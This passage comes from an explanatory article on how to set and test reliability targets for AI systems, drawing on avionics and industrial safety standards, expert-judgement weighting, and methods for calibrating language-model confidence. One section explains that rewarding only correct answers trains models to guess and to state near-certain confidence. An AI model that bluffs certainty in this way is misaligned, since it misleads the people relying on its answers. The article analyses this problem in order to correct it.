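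A fleet accumulates hours quickly, so even a system that averages one failure per billion hours may fail in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They thought that rate was a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many.

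For industrial equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, the general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508. It has four safety integrity levels. The target is a probability of dangerous failure per demand if a safety function acts only occasionally, like a shutdown system, and a frequency of dangerous failure per hour if it acts often or continuously. A summary by the software company itemis puts the loosest level at up to one failure in ten demands and the strictest at fewer than one in 10,000. Nobody may claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a safety function that a single system carries out.

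A buyer of AI should also check whether a failure limit is stated per demand or per hour. A dose checker that answers one question per prescription needs a limit per demand, but software that steers an aircraft needs one per hour. Comparing the two requires knowing how many demands occur in an hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli give the example of a controller that handles ten inputs a second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. To meet that limit, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵.

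### Whether a test could show that the budget is met

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For each IEC 61508 level, the table uses this bound to give the amount of failure-free testing that would show a rate below the upper end of the level's range.

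| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

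To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The hospital would need only 60 dangerous orders without a miss to show that it meets its 5% limit. Those orders must resemble the ones the hospital gets, and 60 nearly identical warfarin orders wouldn't count as 60 trials.

The system also needs an error rate below the maximum allowed to have a good chance of passing. A dose checker that misses 5% of dangerous orders would catch all 60 in a test only about 5% of the time. One that misses 0.5% would pass 74% of the time. If the tester allows one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate becomes about 4.7/n, and the test needs 95 dangerous orders instead of 60.

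A calibration target has the same limit. Stating 99.9% confidence means claiming an error rate of one in 1,000, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 3,000 answers at that confidence, all of them correct. Nobody can check a stated confidence of 99.9999999% by counting errors.

For decades, engineers have looked for ways around the limit. NASA's Butler and Finelli examined several in 1993, starting with testing many copies at once. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and few projects could afford more than ten copies.

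Another idea is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation requirement. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because bugs that often cause failures show up early and only those that rarely do are left.

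The third idea, redundancy, is the one most likely to tempt AI developers, who can easily put the same question to three models and take a majority vote. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, that is roughly one failure per 100 million hours, a rate calculated without testing for it directly. But if the programs fail together, the true rate could be as high as on the order of one per 100 hours.

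Showing that the programs fail independently takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable, because both require looking for the same rare coincident failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure. The tester might conclude that the programs were independent and estimate the system's failure rate at three in ten billion hours, when the true rate was hundreds of times higher.

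Experiments give good reason to expect coincident failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even if the programmers never share a mistake. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to language models, which also share much of their training text. Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI agents built on the same model often fail together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

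Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability that it will last another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. An observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Prior beliefs could make up for less testing, but an observer who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of the system surviving a million must more or less believe in those odds before the test starts.

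A developer's good record gives only limited support for trusting its next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, because the next project is never quite like the earlier ones and developers seldom have good evidence that the earlier systems were reliable enough.

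Butler and Finelli allow one exception that fits many uses of AI. A system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly can be tested on years' worth of inputs in a short time. For example, a language model can answer a month's worth of a law firm's questions in minutes. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their aviation requirement is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives one a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month.

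The harder part is finding out which answers were right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at the 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shift to the test itself, including whether its "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, can be trusted. If one in 1,000 entries in the answer key is wrong, a million test questions can't establish an error rate of one in 100,000.

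### When no test is long enough

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead of three billion hours of testing. Manufacturers identify every requirement, confirm that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach to systematic failures, which come from design mistakes rather than worn-out parts. According to the standard, their probability can't in general be quantified, but a developer may treat the numerical target as achieved if the system meets all the standard's requirements.

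Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable result, and that engineers have collected little hard evidence on how much each practice helps. Strigini (2025) complained in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong". The FAA defends keeping the same probability figures since Concorde on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

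This route is much harder for a general-purpose language model. Nobody can list everything a model should do with any text a person might type, so there is no complete set of requirements to verify. Standards bodies are only beginning to address the problem. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Its new scope includes a clarification about artificial intelligence, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

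In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that putting a probability on software failure is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every one. He disagrees with engineers who conclude that nobody should do it, and argues that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also want to keep quantifying reliability. In 2011 they denied having set a universal limit on the reliability that can be shown, although others often credited them with one of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. What can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and how confident the user needs to be. If the evidence falls short, they would rather see the requirement openly relaxed, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than see the evidence overstated.

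A buyer can often avoid the problem by changing the AI's role. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can't establish the failure rates avionics needs. But the hospital could set a limit of 5%, which was easy to test, because nurses catch most of what the system misses. The FAA's ban on single failures that cause catastrophes is a good rule here too. If one wrong answer from a model could kill someone, there should be another safeguard between the answer and the patient.

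### Whether anyone can check the output

Test results describe a system's average behaviour. That average matters much less if someone can check each output before acting on it, because a wrong answer then wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

A machine-checked proof is the clearest case. The model may produce a hundred bad proofs for every good one, but a small program called a proof checker accepts only those in which every step follows. A buyer can therefore insist on correctness without knowing anything about the model's reliability or confidence. Someone must still confirm that the statement proved is the one intended. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a deeper problem than mistakes in the proofs, since a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. For example, a proof that dosing software never exceeds the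 maximum in its table does not protect patients if that maximum is wrong.

Other outputs are partly checkable. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained apparent AI errors, including references that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court. A clerk with a legal database could have found both. A lawyer can read a real case and decide whether it supports the argument that cites it. Both checks can happen before the document is released, so a correctness target is reasonable. The model's confidence is useful mainly for deciding which citations to read most carefully.

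A calibration target suits outputs such as forecasts, which can't be checked when they are made but can be checked later. After a few hundred forecasts of river floods, someone can compare the stated chances with how often floods followed. This requires somebody to record every forecast and its outcome, including the forecasts that nobody acted on.

Sometimes acting on an output hides whether it was right. If a model warns that a dose is dangerous and the doctor lowers it, nobody will learn what the original dose would have done. A hospital that checks the model only against patient harm will therefore have outcomes mainly for the orders the model did not flag. The hospital can fill some of the gap by asking a panel of pharmacists to judge a random sample of all orders, but this tests whether the model agrees with the panel.

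For some questions, nobody ever learns the answer. A model may estimate the chance that a patient who died would have lived under another treatment, or the chance of an accident so rare that it may not happen in a century. In these cases, nobody can show directly that the system meets either target. A developer can still state a confidence, but has no record of outcomes to compare it with.

### Cooke's method

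Nuclear engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. Regulators wanted probabilities for reactor accidents that had never happened, and many of the numbers could come only from expert judgement. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, documented how its experts arrived at their estimates. That record showed how widely the experts disagreed, but it didn't settle which of them to believe.

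In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for assessing experts' estimates. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

These three values divide the possibilities into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 calibration questions, about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine in each of the middle ranges and one above the high figure. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert whose counts in the four ranges are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores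 about 0.62, which is consistent with good calibration. If the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the true values fell outside the low and high figures, and the score is about 0.00014.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, or how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with a broad background distribution. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Accuracy dominates the product because it can vary by a factor of thousands between experts, while informativeness varies much less. With the best choice of cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

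In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the conventional level for rejecting a hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. In the few studies that asked experts to rank the members of their own group, the rankings were negatively correlated with measured performance, so asking the experts to identify the best among them didn't work.

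Cooke's weighted combination had a better combined score than two simpler ways of averaging the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours the method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and score the result. When analysts set the weights on some of the calibration questions and scored the combination on the others, it lost some statistical accuracy but still beat equal weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who practise the method. Its use has spread well beyond nuclear safety. The World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food, and volcanologists have used it for years on Montserrat.

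A buyer could treat an AI model as one of Cooke's experts and test it on questions with known answers before asking it questions whose answers aren't known. An early study found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance in their own field, so a good calibration score on trivia is little reason to trust a model on reactor valves. The test questions should concern facts that emerged after the model was trained, because it may have read the answers to older questions during training. Even then, the buyer has to assume that the model's performance on the test carries over to the questions without known answers. The method gives a reason to prefer one source to another, but it doesn't show that either has met its target.

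### What regulators and developers ask for

Current rules mostly concern accuracy and leave the required level to the manufacturer and the intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of accuracy. In 2021 regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning, which say that users should receive clear information about the model's performance, including in relevant subgroups, and its known limitations. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for all devices or requires a device to attach calibrated confidence to each output. IEC 61508 doesn't add either requirement, because it excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series of standards.

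Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A provider could comply by declaring one well-supported accuracy figure and nothing about confidence.

AI developers go further on uncertainty in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, but they don't commit to numbers. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order matches the argument for abstention, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a developer would need to know to set a threshold. In its constitution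 for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The document sets no maximum calibration error and includes no test that customers could use to hold the company to that standard.

A buyer who needs a specific reliability figure will have to put it in the contract, along with the test used to measure it, the definition of failure and the conditions of use.

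### Four uses compared

The table below applies the procedure to four uses. All the budgets are illustrative except the one for flight control, which comes from the FAA. The budget for the flood forecast is a tolerance on calibration, meaning that the frequency of floods should be within five percentage points of the stated chance. Checking this at a stated chance of 30% takes about 320 independent forecasts. The fallback is what happens when the system doesn't answer. It matters most for flight control, because a system can't safely abstain halfway through a landing unless something else takes over at once.

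| | Drug-dose check | Legal citation | Flood forecast | Flight-control command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Passes a dangerous dose | Cites a case that doesn't exist or doesn't support the point | States a chance that doesn't match how often floods follow | Causes or contributes to a catastrophic failure condition |
| Budget | 5% of dangerous orders | No invented cases; 1% of real cases misdescribed | Within 5 points of the observed frequency | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition |
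| Can a test show it? | Yes, with 60 dangerous orders and no misses | Yes for misdescribed cases, with 300 citations and no errors; no test can show zero inventions | Yes for common floods; no for once-a-century floods | No; it would take 3 billion failure-free hours |
| Can anyone check each output in time? | Partly, against published dose limits | Yes, before filing | No, but the outcome is known within days | No, with ten or more commands a second |
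| Fallback | Pharmacist reviews the order | Lawyer finds and reads the case | Duty forecaster decides | Simpler, certified controller takes over |
| Target | Correctness for the orders it passes; calibration to decide which ones go to the pharmacist | Correctness, with a database search for every case | Calibration, plus a Brier score to reward discrimination | Correctness, which nobody can show for a general-purpose model, so it shouldn't have control |

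## Getting calibrated confidence from a model

A language model's answer does not come with the probability that it is correct, so someone has to estimate that separately. The four main ways to do this measure different things and need different kinds of access to the model, so a hospital that rents a model over the internet and can't inspect its internals may not be able to use all of them.

| Source of confidence | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
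|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write these words | The probability behind each word, which some companies don't provide | Almost none |
| A stated number | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Text only | A few more words, or a second question |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives the same answer again | Text only | Several more answers, plus the work of grouping them by meaning |
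| A trained estimator | How much this case resembles earlier cases the model got right | Usually the model's internal state, plus graded answers | Training once, then very little |

### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter, that token's probability can serve as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be very different from the probability that the answer is correct.

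Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give two reasons for the difference. Each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, even if it adds no meaning, and different phrasings of the same answer split the probability between them. They tested a version averaged over answer length on open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. In free text, it was generally a poor guide to correctness, and it did not improve with more capable models as multiple-choice probabilities did.

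One remedy is to add up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assesses a patient and assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt might change these figures to 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" stays at 60%. Dixon treats that 60% as a measurement of the model's language rather than the probability that the case is urgent, and in the example a correction based on past cases lowers it to 51%.

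Another remedy is to ask a second question with a one-token answer. The user shows the model its own reply, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If the model puts 63% on "True" and 7% on "False", the confidence is 63/(63 + 7), or 90%. Researchers call this measure P(True). It avoids the problem of wording, but it still requires access to token probabilities.

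### Asking for a number

Anyone who can use a model can ask how sure it is. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its full reply, then asks for a confidence score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The model writes this score as text, and it learns to write text from people, who are often badly calibrated about unfamiliar subjects.

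Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether the confidence a model reports reflects anything stable. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues had decided in advance to require correlations of at least 0.60, but the three pairs of formats correlated at 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07.

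The model also stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Under that scoring, it should pass only when its confidence is below two-thirds, yet it passed on 27% of those same questions.

Larger and newer models can do much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. Both figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively.

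Even with these models, the wording of the request mattered. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in different words, in one case asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The new wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. A hospital that changes its confidence prompt therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

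Stated confidence numbers also tend to bunch at a few values, which leaves few places to set a threshold. A user with access to token probabilities can get more varied numbers, because a model that writes "95" also gave some probability to other digits. Suppose a model states its confidence as one digit, where 9 means 90% to 100% and 7 means 70% to 80%. If it puts 60% on "9" and 40% on "7", the weighted average of the midpoints is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75%, or 87%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this formula. In a comparison in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), reaching at least 98% accuracy required rejecting 39.7% of cases with plain stated numbers, but only 28.1% with the digit probabilities.

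Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure", which researchers convert into numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats these hedges as a separate signal from stated percentages. It cites earlier research in which hedges were often better calibrated than other signals available from a single reply without access to the model's internals. This may be because people usually express doubt in words, so models have seen far more examples of hedging than of percentages.

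### Agreement among repeated answers

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a pharmacist's system queries a model ten times about whether an antibiotic is safe with warfarin. Seven replies warn of bleeding, two report no interaction and one recommends a different blood test. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence as an answer's share of the replies, so the most common answer here has 70% confidence. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread over all three answers, is about 1.16 bits.

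The seven warnings will probably be worded differently, so a program first has to group the replies by meaning. A second language model usually does this by comparing the replies in pairs, which takes up to 45 comparisons for ten replies. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that this step can merge different answers that look alike. General measures of meaning rate 52, 53 and 54 as similar, even if only one of them solves the problem. The same mistake with drug doses would make a model appear confident when its answers varied between 5 mg and 50 mg. Shi and colleagues therefore add a check that suits the type of answer, such as comparing the numerical values.

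Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, giving a confidence of 100%. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question, and all three agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A user can also produce false agreement by accident by turning off the randomness, because the model then gives the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is reliable.

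Studies differ on how well agreement works. Meyer and colleagues found it to be the weakest signal, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and the best Brier score of the signals they compared. The difference probably comes from the models. Those that Ghosh and colleagues tested were right on only 28% of the questions in that comparison, and a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek and Sonnet were right more than 90% of the time, so a larger share of their few errors may have been wrong answers that they repeat across samples. That study also used only three extra samples, which allow just four levels of agreement and therefore rank answers coarsely.

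### An estimator that reads the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state and estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. To train one, a developer has the model answer many questions, grades the answers and fits the classifier to the grades.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe that leaves the model unchanged with methods that also adjust the model slightly, so that its hidden states carry more information about correctness. The probe alone did well on multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers required the adjustments. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat both prompting and sampling, and were nearly as useful as 20,000. A hospital pharmacy could grade 1,000 answers in a few weeks.

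It isn't obvious what such an estimator learns. Kapoor and colleagues imagine a friend who dabbles in many languages, and a listener with a spreadsheet of her error rate in each. The listener can predict her errors by recognising the language from its sound, without understanding a word. An estimator might similarly learn that the model often answers tax law questions incorrectly, without considering the answer itself.

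To find out, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting estimator did about as well as a plain probe but clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers, so the best estimators seem to use both the topic and the answer. Ghosh and colleagues found another reason for caution when they trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its answers would disagree. Probes on factual questions could do this from very early layers, but in nine of 11 tests a classifier based only on which words were in the question did at least as well.

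The estimator needs a hidden state, but this can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer, so the method can work for models whose hidden states a customer can't access. In one test by Kapoor and colleagues, an estimator built on Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than one built on LLaMA-2 itself. A hospital could therefore use an open model to estimate how likely a closed model's answers are to be correct, provided it has enough graded answers from the closed model.

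### Confidence in each part of a long reply

A patient summary might contain thirty statements, one of them wrong. A single confidence level for the whole summary can't show the doctor which statement to check. The usual solution is to split the reply into claims that someone could check separately and attach a confidence level to each.

Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. A second model checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. The researchers reviewed the 20 claims it judged false and overturned 15 of those verdicts, which shows how hard it is to automate the grading. Of the 100 claims, 83 had support, five were false, and the other 12 could not be settled from Wikipedia. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the false ones. A doctor would be unlikely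 to treat 83% as a warning.

Claims in an argument or a calculation depend on each other, and often only the final result can be graded. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. The training combined the step confidences into one number, which was compared with whether the final answer was right, and the paper tried two ways of combining them.

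Multiplying the step confidences assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence at every step, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is a reasonable confidence for the whole solution, so training does little to lower the 80%, and the step confidences don't show which step failed. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, at least one step has to fall to 11% to give the same result, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step. In tests on hard problems, the lowest-confidence version separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product version and 0.62 for the untrained model.

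### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Suppose a hospital grades 200 of a model's answers. The model stated 90% confidence on 100 of them and got 75 right, and stated 80% on the other 100 and got 67 right. Its calibration error is 14 points. The hospital can't retrain the model, but it can replace each stated confidence with a more accurate one before anyone uses it.

Temperature scaling does this with one adjustable number, T. It takes the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right, divides by T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. When T is 2, the calculation amounts to taking the square root of the odds:

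- 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The square root is 3 to 1, or 75%.
- 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The square root is 2 to 1, or 67%.

The corrected numbers match the hospital's results almost exactly. In practice, a program finds the T that best fits a set of graded answers set aside for this purpose, and Kapoor and colleagues used 2,000.

Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't repair a model that states 90% on answers that are right 30% of the time. Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier, can do so because it adds a second number that shifts all the odds up or down:

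new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0.

As long as a is positive, neither method changes how answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Every threshold on the corrected scale also matches one on the original scale. In the hospital's case, a 70% threshold on the corrected numbers lets through exactly the same answers as an 84.5% threshold on the original numbers. The correction helps the hospital choose the right threshold, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

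Ghosh and colleagues' results show that stated confidence can be well calibrated but uninformative. On the 842 questions for which they had all the signals, stated confidence had a calibration error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.8 for agreement among samples. But in nine of the ten groups of questions, the calibrated version of stated confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed near the models' average accuracy, so it gave little information about individual answers. Its Brier score was 0.171, worse than the 0.147 for agreement.

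To get a better ranking, a developer has to use a better signal or change the model.

### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Developers train many of today's models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the standard version for reasoning models, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

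A guess with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, naming a random date therefore earns more on average (1/365) than abstaining. Penalizing errors and abstentions equally doesn't change this, because guessing still can't score lower than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage stating complete certainty in every answer.

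Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and they subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which is the same as 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

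p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70%, 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.45 by stating 50%.

At the peak, the model's expected reward is p², which grows with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and it doesn't have to give up accuracy to state calibrated confidence. If the reward were the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited in this way.

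Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has an even chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even when the model states exactly 50% confidence. The model would get a higher reward, 0, for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for being right must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the squared error, that maximum is 1, equal to the reward for being right. The logarithmic score has no maximum, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero.

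This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, the model should always answer and state how likely it is to be right. The user then uses the answer only if that probability meets their threshold.

### The MIT experiments

Damani and colleagues at MIT call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it and then states its confidence.

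One experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question set whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both needed paragraphs, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The researchers then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

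| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

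The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, which suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the untrained model's, but only because its accuracy rose towards its confidence. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

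RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports reductions in calibration error of up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but on the six unfamiliar sets the error fell by only just over half, from 46 points to 21. An average gap of 21 points is too large for anyone to rely on a 95% threshold. On some unfamiliar questions, the model also gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

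Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and some came from the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 37 points to 34. Telling a model to think about its doubts therefore improves calibration much less than training it to report them.

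A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, was less clearly successful. RLCR cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier also reached 10 points, and it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67. But the classifier is a 7-billion-parameter model, so using it means running two large models. RLCR ranked answers as well as the classifier after a warm-up on 500 example analyses by a stronger model, but the warmed-up version answered only 43.8% of questions outside mathematics correctly, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model.

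### Telling the model the threshold

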